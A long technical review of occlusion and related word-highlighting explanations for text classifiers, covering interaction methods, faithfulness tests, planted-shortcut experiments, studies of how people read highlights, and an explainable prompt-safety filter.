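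ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Total time fell less, by a factor of about three for DistilBERT and five for a larger model that matches images with captions, because ProxySPEX also has to train its trees. For a 256-word review, the tested settings range from 4,096 to 16,384 runs, at least 16 times as many as leave-one-out needs. The trees also did poorly on artificial data in which large interactions had no large subsets.

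A newer method, ProxySHAP, calculates the required interaction scores directly from the trees. According to *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), ProxySPEX approaches the same results as it keeps more coefficients, but requires much more computation.

### Whether people can use a list of interactions

A highlight takes a few seconds to read, while a list of interactions can be long. SPEX found an average of 114 coefficients for reviews of 128 to 255 words, and 370 for the shortest reviews. Kang and colleagues say that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to understand than single scores.

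*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions the evidence that SPEX's interactions match human judgment. The annotators marked supporting facts without grouping them, but SPEX reports combinations. Overlap between the two shows that SPEX found relevant text, but not that people would combine the facts in the same way.

One remedy is to use interactions to decide what to highlight, instead of printing the whole list. A strong positive interaction between "not" and "bad" is a reason to highlight "not bad" as one phrase. For the few largest pairs, a tool could also show the four versions of the text with their outputs, which readers can understand without a formula.

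Another objection is that each interaction index divides credit by its own convention. Suppose an answer needs three sentences, and the output rises by 6 only when all three are present. The interaction of any two of them could be any of these:

| Convention | Interaction of each pair |
|---|---|
| The formula above, with the third sentence present | 6 |
| Shapley interaction index, which averages over the third sentence being present or absent | 3 |
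| Shapley–Taylor index for pairs, which divides the 6 points among the three pairs | 2 |
| Möbius coefficient, with the third sentence absent | 0 |

All four conventions describe the same model, and Butler and colleagues give formulas for calculating the last three from one set of Fourier coefficients. The objection is therefore about presentation, but a reader who sees only "0" could draw a very different conclusion from one who sees only "6". In the invented classifier, no rule joins more than two words, so the interaction between "not" and "bad" is 3 under all four conventions.

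The choice of index may matter less for finding the important interactions than for measuring their strength. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used SPEX to select interactions in tabular data, then built simpler models from them. With one interaction, those models had an average rank between 1.56 and 1.91 across six indices, compared with 3.56 and 6.71 for two older selection methods (lower is better). The study measured prediction on tabular data, so it is only indirect evidence about text classifiers.

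Instability is probably a more serious problem than either of these. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* made trivial changes to prompts, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In its case studies, 60–80% of the large interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. Interactions among many words were the least stable. These were general-purpose models, but it is easy to run the same check on a classifier by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and recalculating the interactions.

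For short texts, testing every pair of phrases avoids the larger, less stable combinations and does not assume that interactions are rare. A text with 20 phrases takes 211 runs, including the single phrases and the full text. The invented review has four phrases and takes 11. These runs show the interaction of −3 between "Superb acting" and "a wonderful cast", but not the one between "not" and "bad", because both words are in the same phrase.

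## Testing whether the highlights are faithful

A highlight can look right to a person and still misdescribe the classifier. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) defines *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person.

Plausibility and faithfulness can differ because models and people can reach the same answer in different ways. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical classifier that detects cancer from a watermark on the image. A faithful highlight would mark the watermark, which a doctor would find absurd. A highlight on the tumor would look sensible but be wrong. Agreement with human judgment is therefore evidence only of plausibility.

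### What a correct score can still get wrong

A leave-one-out score measures exactly how much the output changes when a word is deleted. Deleting "not" lowers the invented classifier's logit from 3 to 0, and anyone who repeats the deletion will get the same result. But it may be wrong to infer from this change that the model relied on "not".

That step can fail in two ways. The output may change because the gap itself disturbed the model, a problem called missingness bias. Or the output may stay the same because another word supplies the same evidence, as "wonderful" does when "superb" is masked.

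Madsen and colleagues' 2026 paper on Steerling-8B divides faithfulness into two conditions that cover both failures. *Agreement* means that the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of a stated set of changes to the input. *Validity* means that the model's training included inputs with that kind of change.

Leave-one-out scores perfectly predict the effect of deleting a single word, because each score is the measured effect of that deletion. They are much less accurate for deletions of two words. Adding the two scores misjudges the combined effect by 3 logits, both for "not bad" and for "superb" and "wonderful" together. An explanation can therefore be faithful for some changes and not others, so a claim of faithfulness means little unless the changes are specified. Validity fails for most fine-tuned classifiers because they learned their labels from whole texts.

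Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about a close relative of occlusion. Their score compares, as a ratio, the probability of a model's response given the full prompt with its probability when one token could be anything. They argue that the score provides its own evaluation of correctness because it is derived from statistical first principles. The derivation guarantees that the score measures this ratio, but a reader may mean something else by "important".

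### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most widely used tests of faithfulness remove several words at once. For the *k* words with the highest scores, they are:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k words)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should lower the output. Sufficiency should be low, despite its name, because keeping only the important words should preserve the output. Researchers usually take *f* to be the probability of the predicted label, but the invented review uses logits because they are easier to follow. The table uses *k* = 2, which is 20% of the ten words.

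| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad", the two highest leave-one-out scores | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| "superb" and "wonderful", which both score 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The words that leave-one-out ranks highest do worse on both tests than two words with scores of zero. The scores are correct, but they measure the effect of removing one word at a time, while the tests measure the effect of removing or keeping several words together.

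The results also depend on *k*, so researchers average over several values. Hase and colleagues kept 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens when measuring sufficiency. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, average over every possible number of words, from none to all *L* of them:

average comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [f(x) − f(x without the top l words)]

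The sum runs from *l* = 0 to *l* = *L*, and average sufficiency has the same form. If tied words keep their order in the text, the leave-one-out ranking of the invented review gets 1.64 for comprehensiveness and 1.82 for sufficiency. The Shapley ranking gets 4.73 and 1.45, which is better on both. Part of its lead in comprehensiveness comes from ranking "bad" last, because once "not" and both words of praise are gone, "bad" pulls the logit down to −3, below the −1 for an empty text.

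Zhou, Booth and colleagues object to removal tests on similar grounds. If either of two features is enough for a prediction, the test treats whichever one it removes first as useless. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects more broadly that these tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. It adds that a large language model may answer from what it learned in training and ignore the input, so masking changes nothing, or may respond to a strange text with unrelated behavior such as a refusal.

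The tests remain popular partly because no alternative is clearly better. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* uses them because they take little computation and favored more faithful explanations in an earlier comparison with four other measures.

### Tests that occlusion is bound to win

The design of some tests determines which explanation method scores best. One such test measures how often removing the highest-ranked word changes the predicted label. Another measures the rank correlation between the explanation's scores and the drop in output when each word is removed alone. Zhou and Shah prove that occlusion gets the best possible result on both. The proof is short because a word's occlusion score is the drop in output when that word is removed.

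Zhou and Shah then apply the same idea to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If the difference between them measures the quality of an explanation, a program can search directly for the word ranking that maximizes it. Their search tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries every remaining word in second place, and so on. The table shows results for a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on short film reviews.

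| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Top word changes the label | Words removed before the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Gradient size | 0.327 | 0.108 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 16.9% | 39.6% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 23.0% | 36.1% |
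| Direct search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 3.4% | 72.3% |

(Gradient size is how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in a word's embedding. Integrated gradients add up such sensitivities along a path from a blank input to the real one.)

Occlusion comes first in only one column, where the test repeats occlusion's own procedure and no other method can beat it. On the tests that remove many words, it is roughly level with integrated gradients and behind LIME and SHAP, which base their scores on texts with many words missing. Each method does best when the test resembles its own procedure. Pham and colleagues found the same pattern for deletion and replacement.

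The direct search did reasonably well on other tests, so Zhou and Shah see little evidence that it merely exploits the measure. A faster version that keeps only one partial ranking still beat LIME on the combined measure, and took 0.38 seconds per explanation instead of 4.75. Anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the definition of a good explanation seems to have little reason to use any other method.

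A test can also be broken. Zhou and Shah examined one that measures whether the classifier's output rises steadily as a program adds words in order of importance, starting with the least important. A random ranking scored highest, at 0.599, and occlusion scored 0.396.

### Scores that differ between similar models

Removal tests can also give very different results for two classifiers with similar accuracy. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) compared BERT and RoBERTa on four tasks. They ranked tokens with integrated gradients, then replaced them with the unknown-word token, starting with the highest-ranked, until the predicted label changed. Their fidelity score is 100 minus the average percentage of tokens replaced. A text whose label never changes gets the worst possible score.

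| Task | F1, BERT / RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT / RoBERTa | Label never changes, BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35% / 35.5% |
| Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9% / 86% |
| Toxicity of news comments | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88% / 94% |
| Opinions on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5% / 14% |

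On Wikipedia comments, the two models are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. An earlier study took lower scores like these as a sign that RoBERTa might be less interpretable. Crothers and colleagues point out that about 91% of the comments are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. A model that still classifies the shortened comment as harmless is usually correct, but its fidelity score is lower as a result.

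The invented classifier has the same problem. It labels "The plot is bad." and every shorter version of it negative, including an empty text. So every ranking of those four words would get the worst score, even one that correctly puts "bad" first.

A classifier's confidence can also rise as more words are masked. In a positive review containing "The beautiful images and solemn words", Crothers and colleagues masked the three most important words, and one classifier's confidence fell from 99.1% to 71.7%. It then rose to 94.8% when they masked "The" and "and". They conclude that removal scores can be used to compare explanations of one model, but not to show that one model is more interpretable than another.

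### Comparing highlights with random words

A raw removal score is hard to interpret even for a single model, because removing almost anything can damage a text. *ICE*, a 2026 framework by Abhinaba Basu and Pavan Chakraborty, therefore compares the highlighted words with random words. It starts from the share of the prediction that survives when only the highlighted words are kept:

retention = [f(highlighted words only) − f(empty text)] / [f(x) − f(empty text)]

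In the invented review, keeping only "not" and "bad" gives a logit of 0, so they retain (0 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.25 of the prediction. The next step is to calculate the same fraction for random sets of equal size. Of the 45 possible pairs of words, 27 retain less than 0.25, so "not" and "bad" have a win rate of 60%. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation faithful above 60%, weakly faithful from 55% to 60%, near random from 50% to 55%, and anti-faithful below 50%, so this one is on the boundary between weakly faithful and faithful.

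The researchers tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, using 500 examples per dataset: short film reviews, long film reviews, pairs of sentences and news topics. They highlighted the top 20% of tokens by attention or gradient and compared each highlight with 50 random sets of tokens. They removed the other tokens by deleting them or by replacing them with tokens from other texts, after filtering out words that give away the label.

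The largest gap between these two operators was 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2's attention highlights on sentence pairs. Their win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, so the same highlights looked faithful under one operator and worse than random under the other. Gradient highlights for the same model and task stayed at about 83–84%, so attention looked better than gradients with deletion but worse with replacement.

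Most gaps were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points on short texts. Switching operators moved the win rate across the 55% line in five of the 28 comparisons that used attention. The win rate shifted more in a small extra test of attention highlights on GPT-2, where it was 59.8% with deletion and 12.9% with the unknown-word token. Basu and Chakraborty explain that masking makes models of this type produce degenerate outputs.

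With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random, most of them with gradient highlights. In a review that called a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, the gradient method highlighted the word "a". But some of the 18 were only just below 50%, so "anti-faithful" is a strong word for them.

Many of these failures would be easy to miss without random baselines. A further 120 tests removed steps from the written reasoning of larger models. A conventional comprehensiveness score and *ICE* disagreed in 53 of these tests (44%), and in 49 of those 53, only the conventional score was favorable.

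Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether win rates for three models on sentence pairs correlated with how much the highlights overlapped with words that people had marked as the reason for the label. They found no detectable correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value for every model and method), although the sample could have missed a true correlation smaller than about 0.14. This supports treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties.

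The main experiments didn't include occlusion, so they provide no direct evidence about how faithful it is. But they suggest that if a program scores phrases by deleting them, a good test result is more convincing when the highlighted phrases also beat random text of the same length with the removed text replaced instead of deleted.

Highlights that do well on average may also be unreliable for an individual text. In an additional test on BERT, LIME's highlights beat random words by a statistically significant margin on 11.4% of short film reviews and on none of the long ones. A high win rate shows only that the highlighted words are associated with changes in the output, not how the network uses them.

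### Planting the answer in the training data

A more direct approach is to train a classifier whose evidence is known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real texts and let the tokens determine the labels. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- one token that gives away the label;
- a token that does so only if a second token is also present;
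- two tokens whose order determines the label.

They then trained one model on the original data and another on a mixture of original and altered texts. On new texts with the shortcut, the model trained on the mixture was at least 99.7% accurate, while the other was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This shows that the shortcut was driving the mixture-trained model's predictions, so a good explanation of them should rank the shortcut's tokens first.

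For BERT, gradient size had a precision (the share of top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut) of at least 0.99 in seven of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. LIME used 3,000 masked copies per text, with the unknown-word token as the mask. Its precision was 0.98 to 1.00 for single-token shortcuts but only 0.59 to 0.88 for two-token shortcuts. Gradient size did worse on an LSTM, where it often found only about half of the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues conclude that success with one model or a simple shortcut is little evidence of success with others.

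They did not test occlusion, and their setup could put it at a disadvantage. Suppose a review full of praise also contains the token for "positive". Deleting the token leaves the praise, so the prediction may stay the same even though the model used the token.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues avoid this by assigning the labels at random, which makes the original text useless for prediction. They then change particular words to match the new labels. In one experiment on beer reviews, they changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

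Zhou and Shah also used random labels, and they did include occlusion. The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top.

| Planted evidence | Occlusion | Gradient size | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, such as "terrible" or "excellent" | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| A sentence, such as "A total waste of time." | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
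| Common words and punctuation throughout the text | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Occlusion is perfect when a single word carries the evidence, but it is the worst of the four methods when the evidence is spread out. Redundancy probably explains much of this difference, since about 27% of the words in the spread-out version carried the label and deleting one left many others.

The result for planted sentences is harder to judge because the test counts every word of the sentence as correct, while a model might recognize the sentence from "waste" alone. Zhou and Shah masked single words, and masking the whole sentence might well have found it more reliably.

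Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights that feature. For phrase masking, it would make sense to plant phrases, including some that repeat the same evidence. Passing this test is limited evidence, because a real classifier may depend on patterns that nobody thought to plant.

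### Occlusion against other methods

Occlusion often does well against gradient-based methods. Jourdan and colleagues chose it for their system because an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, found it more faithful than four gradient-based methods on both an LSTM and BERT. Zhou and Shah's results are less clear, since integrated gradients narrowly beat occlusion on comprehensiveness and gradient size did better on scattered evidence. Some disagreement is normal, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

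Methods that mask many combinations of words have a more consistent advantage. In a 2026 test on 100 texts, Delaunay found that LIME, KernelSHAP and a variant of SHAP did better than leave-one-out on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In one set of results, removing the words ranked highest by LIME lowered the log-odds by 4.80, compared with 4.71 for KernelSHAP and 4.14 for leave-one-out. These tests remove words in groups, which favors methods that mask combinations, but the advantage can be real because leave-one-out misses redundant evidence.

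### Removing equal amounts of text

Comparisons between words and phrases also favor phrases unless each method removes the same amount of text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore removes the same number of tokens for every type of explanation and adds a random baseline of the same size.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a related bias in tests that remove words at random. In these "soft" tests, the probability of keeping a word is its score, which ranges from 0 to 1. A method that gives higher scores on average therefore keeps more words and may look better for that reason alone.

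Their solution is to raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Suppose a two-word text has scores of 0.64 and 0.16, which keep 40% of the words on average. Raising both scores to the power of 0.5 gives 0.8 and 0.4, which keep 60% on average. The words keep the same ranking. Repeating the test with different target shares also shows whether a method finds a few decisive words or evidence spread across the text. In their comparison on Llama and Mistral, no method was consistently best when the test kept the highest-scoring words.

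The correction doesn't suit every set of occlusion scores. Eight of the ten words in the invented review score 0, and 0 raised to any positive power is still 0. The test therefore can't keep more than 20% of the words on average, no matter how the other two scores change. To keep more, someone would first have to replace the zeros with small positive values, and the choice of values could affect the result.

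Huang and Chan also separate two effects of removing a word, the loss of its content and the shift in the model's attention weights. In one version of their test, the model recalculates the weights for the altered text. The other version keeps the original weights, so the change comes mainly from the lost content. Ordinary occlusion combines both effects.

### Testing on inputs the model knows

Masking equal amounts of text doesn't make the masked text familiar to the model, so Madsen and colleagues insist on validity and train their model on masked text.

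Basu and Chakraborty prefer to test the model without fine-tuning it. They contrast *ICE* with F-Fidelity, an earlier method that fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing an explanation. In their view, F-Fidelity measures how faithful the explanation would be if the model understood such inputs, but an auditor needs to know how faithful it is to the model people actually use.

Even training on every possible gap would not guarantee agreement. If the invented classifier still followed the same four rules afterwards, its leave-one-out scores would not show that "superb" and "wonderful" are redundant.

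## What a reader may conclude from a highlighted phrase

A highlight on "not bad" in the invented review supports only the claim that deleting those two words, and nothing else, lowers the logit for "positive" from 3 to 2. The claim has to specify the text, the phrase, the removal operator, the label and the scale, because changing any of them can change the number. For example, replacing "not bad" with "really bad" lowers the logit by 3 instead of 1. These details fit in a one-line caption, but many tools show only a color, and readers tend to assume the rest.

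### Common overreadings

A phrase without a highlight may still have influenced the classifier. "Superb acting" scores 0 in the invented review, where it is redundant, but 3 in "The plot is bad. Superb acting." A tool that colors only the top 10% of a text also hides phrases with smaller effects.

A highlight on "not bad" also doesn't prove that the classifier understands negation. The invented classifier only checks whether both words are present, so it gives the same logit of 3 to the original and to this negative review: "The plot is bad. Not superb acting, not a wonderful cast." A simple test is to rewrite a text so that the same words mean something else.

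A phrase can affect a prediction without being good evidence for the label. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial services that screen text for hate speech. The services often relied on group identity terms such as "black", and they flagged too much counter-speech, in which people challenge hateful remarks. An accurate explanation of such a mistake might well highlight "black". A moderator who took the highlight as a reason to remove the post would repeat the classifier's error.

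A high score in one text also does not mean that the phrase matters in others. "Not" scores 3 in the invented review and 0 in "Superb acting, but not a long film." Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can learn general lessons from highlights in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*. Participants guessed whether a classifier had labeled each hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing what the review said about the stay. Some participants saw highlights from LIME or integrated gradients on the 20 training reviews, but nobody saw any on the 10 test reviews.

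When the classifier was a fine-tuned BERT, training with these highlights didn't clearly improve either guessing or editing on the test reviews. Giving each word a single weight for all reviews did help with editing. The weights came from a simpler model that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT.

Participants made more than 40% of their edits on highlighted words, so they seem to have treated highlights as advice about what to change. But editors usually replace a phrase, which can have a very different effect from deleting it. Deleting "not bad" lowers the invented classifier's logit by 1, while changing it to "bad" lowers it by 3. Changing it to "wonderful" also lowers the logit by 1, even though that is higher praise, because the review already contains "superb". Running the classifier again on the edited text shows the effect of a particular edit.

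### How people read colored words

Even people who know what a score means may misjudge how high it is. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in red. For each sentence, participants rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so a word's displayed importance was unrelated to its length or meaning. If longer words still got higher ratings, the difference must have come from the readers.

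The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and real scores from integrated gradients. The table shows which features, other than the shade itself, had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

| Feature | English, random shades | German, random shades | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
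| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Position in the series of 150 sentences | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's shade within its sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Strength of the word's sentiment | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
| Capital letters, grammatical role, place in the sentence | no | yes | no |

In the first study, the shade had by far the strongest effect on ratings, so people did pay attention to the display. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that they rose at first because longer words have a larger colored area. Words with strong sentiment also got higher ratings, perhaps because participants partly judged how important the word would be to *them*. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why punctuation would matter. Another wrote that the model "probably didn't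 even notice" a surname with little or no visible color.

Jacovi and colleagues replicated the effects of word length and position in the series using sentences from Wikipedia. Both papers studied single words. A highlighted phrase covers a larger area, so length might distort its perceived importance even more, but neither paper tested this.

Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in the study with 60 people. Each person saw 50 sentences with the ordinary shading and 50 with each correction. One correction used the results of the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made those words' colors paler or stronger. The other replaced the colors with a bar chart, in which a long word gets no more space than a short one.

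The bar chart removed the effect of word length. The color correction removed the gradual change in ratings over the series, but it introduced a different word-length bias that was just as distorting. Most other biases remained under both. Bars are therefore probably a better choice than colors for phrases of very different lengths.

### Whether highlights help people understand a model

Accurate highlights don't guarantee understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI that classified line graphs. The researchers knew which part of each graph determined the decision and made the highlight overlap that part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practiced on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the decisions for 20 more with highlights but no feedback.

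Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did well above chance, and some whose predictions were accurate described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Baer and colleagues chose graphs so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Readers of text know what the words mean, which could help them or lead them to substitute their own reasoning for the model's.

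People may also accept a prediction when its highlights are wrong. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022), participants should have agreed with predictions shown with the original highlights and disagreed when the highlights had been altered. They chose correctly in only 6.43 of 10 cases on average, and they often agreed with predictions that had altered highlights.

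Many readers prefer a written explanation to highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare the two as explanations of why a product review was fake or genuine. Participants rated the written explanations higher on all six qualities measured, including trust and understandability. The six results overlap, since ratings of satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated (0.99).

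The preference is clear, but it doesn't show that the written explanations were faithful, and the study did not assess this. A large language model wrote them after being told to classify each review and justify the result with the kinds of clues that ten people had mentioned in interviews. Explanations based on how people judge reviews should sound convincing to people, whatever clues a classifier used.

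Participants couldn't tell why the highlighted words mattered, and one asked for a short note beside each highlight. For an occlusion explanation, that note could state what the program removed and how much the output changed.

### A filter that marks the unsafe words

An operator who misreads highlighted words may misjudge whether a chatbot's safety filter was right to block a request. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents LEG, a filter that classifies requests as safe or unsafe and marks words to explain the decision. LEG has two classification heads that share one language model, one to classify the request and one to label each word. The marked words are therefore a second prediction, learned from labeled examples, and don't measure which words affected the first.

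Islam and Surdeanu used GPT-4o-mini to produce the word labels. For every request in the training data, they asked it why the request was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, so one question always had a false premise. Each time, they also asked for a list of the relevant words. They kept only the words that appeared in both lists, and only if the model classified the request correctly both times.

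For the request "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data", the first list contained "hack into" and "steal personal data". The second contained "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The final labels were "hack" and "steal personal data". This procedure produced word labels for 66% to 86% of the requests, depending on the dataset, and LEG learned only the overall verdict for the rest.

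The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for how well the marked words match GPT-4o-mini's labels. All three methods use the larger model size, and each was trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, explaining a separate filter | 45.94 | 39.88 | 21.47 |
| Word labeler with no request classifier | 69.53 | 70.36 | 45.49 |
| LEG | 79.60 | 75.83 | 65.99 |

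LEG's lead over SHAP is large, but the comparison favors LEG. LEG was trained on these word labels, while SHAP used them only to set the score above which a word counts as unsafe. SHAP was also applied to a different filter, one trained only to classify requests. If that filter relied on "Tell me how to", an accurate explanation would highlight those words and score lower as a result.

The middle row is the best evidence that agreement with the labels can't show what a filter used. The word labeler scores 24 to 30 points higher than SHAP, even though it never classifies a request and so has no verdict to explain. A model can learn which words GPT-4o-mini marks as unsafe, but its highlights don't explain how a filter reaches its decisions.

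Islam and Surdeanu also compared the labels with those of a human expert on 50 requests from each dataset. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most disagreements were about where a phrase ends, such as whether to mark "kill" or "kill someone". The agreement supports the labels' plausibility but is not evidence of their faithfulness.

Their masking test is more relevant. They masked the words that LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe and ran the request classifier again. Masking three words lowered the largest version's F1 from 87.75 to 37.8 on AEGIS2.0, but only from 87.97 to 77.68 on WildGuardMix, which suggests that the remaining words were often enough to support the classifier's prediction.

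Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the explanations are faithful. The test shows that the classifier's verdicts often depend on the marked words, at least as a group. But the results don't include a comparison with masking random words, so some of the fall could come from the masks themselves. Removing "hack" and "steal personal data" also makes the example request much less clearly harmful, so a good filter might change its verdict. The test would count that change as an error because it keeps the original label.

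A newer filter from the same research group still relies on these labels. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a much larger model to give a verdict followed by a list of unsafe phrases. It agreed with the labels about as well as LEG did, scoring 77.65, 78.23 and 65.69 on the same three datasets. It can also reconstruct its teacher model's written reasoning, though Islam and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model decides.

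Harmless requests with alarming words, such as "how to kill a Python process?", help test whether a filter considers context. The largest LEG model wrongly flagged 1.6% of such requests when trained on WildGuardMix, but 22% when trained on AEGIS2.0. Highlighting "kill" would look equally sensible from either version, so a reader could not tell from the highlight which one makes more of these errors.

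Suppose a filter blocks "How do I kill this process on my server?" and marks "kill". If masking that word lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.8 to 0.1, the verdict on this request depended heavily on it. The operator can judge separately whether the request is dangerous by reading it. Replacing "kill" with "stop" keeps the meaning without leaving a gap in the sentence. If the probability falls by about as much, the filter was probably reacting to the word and not to what the person wanted to do.
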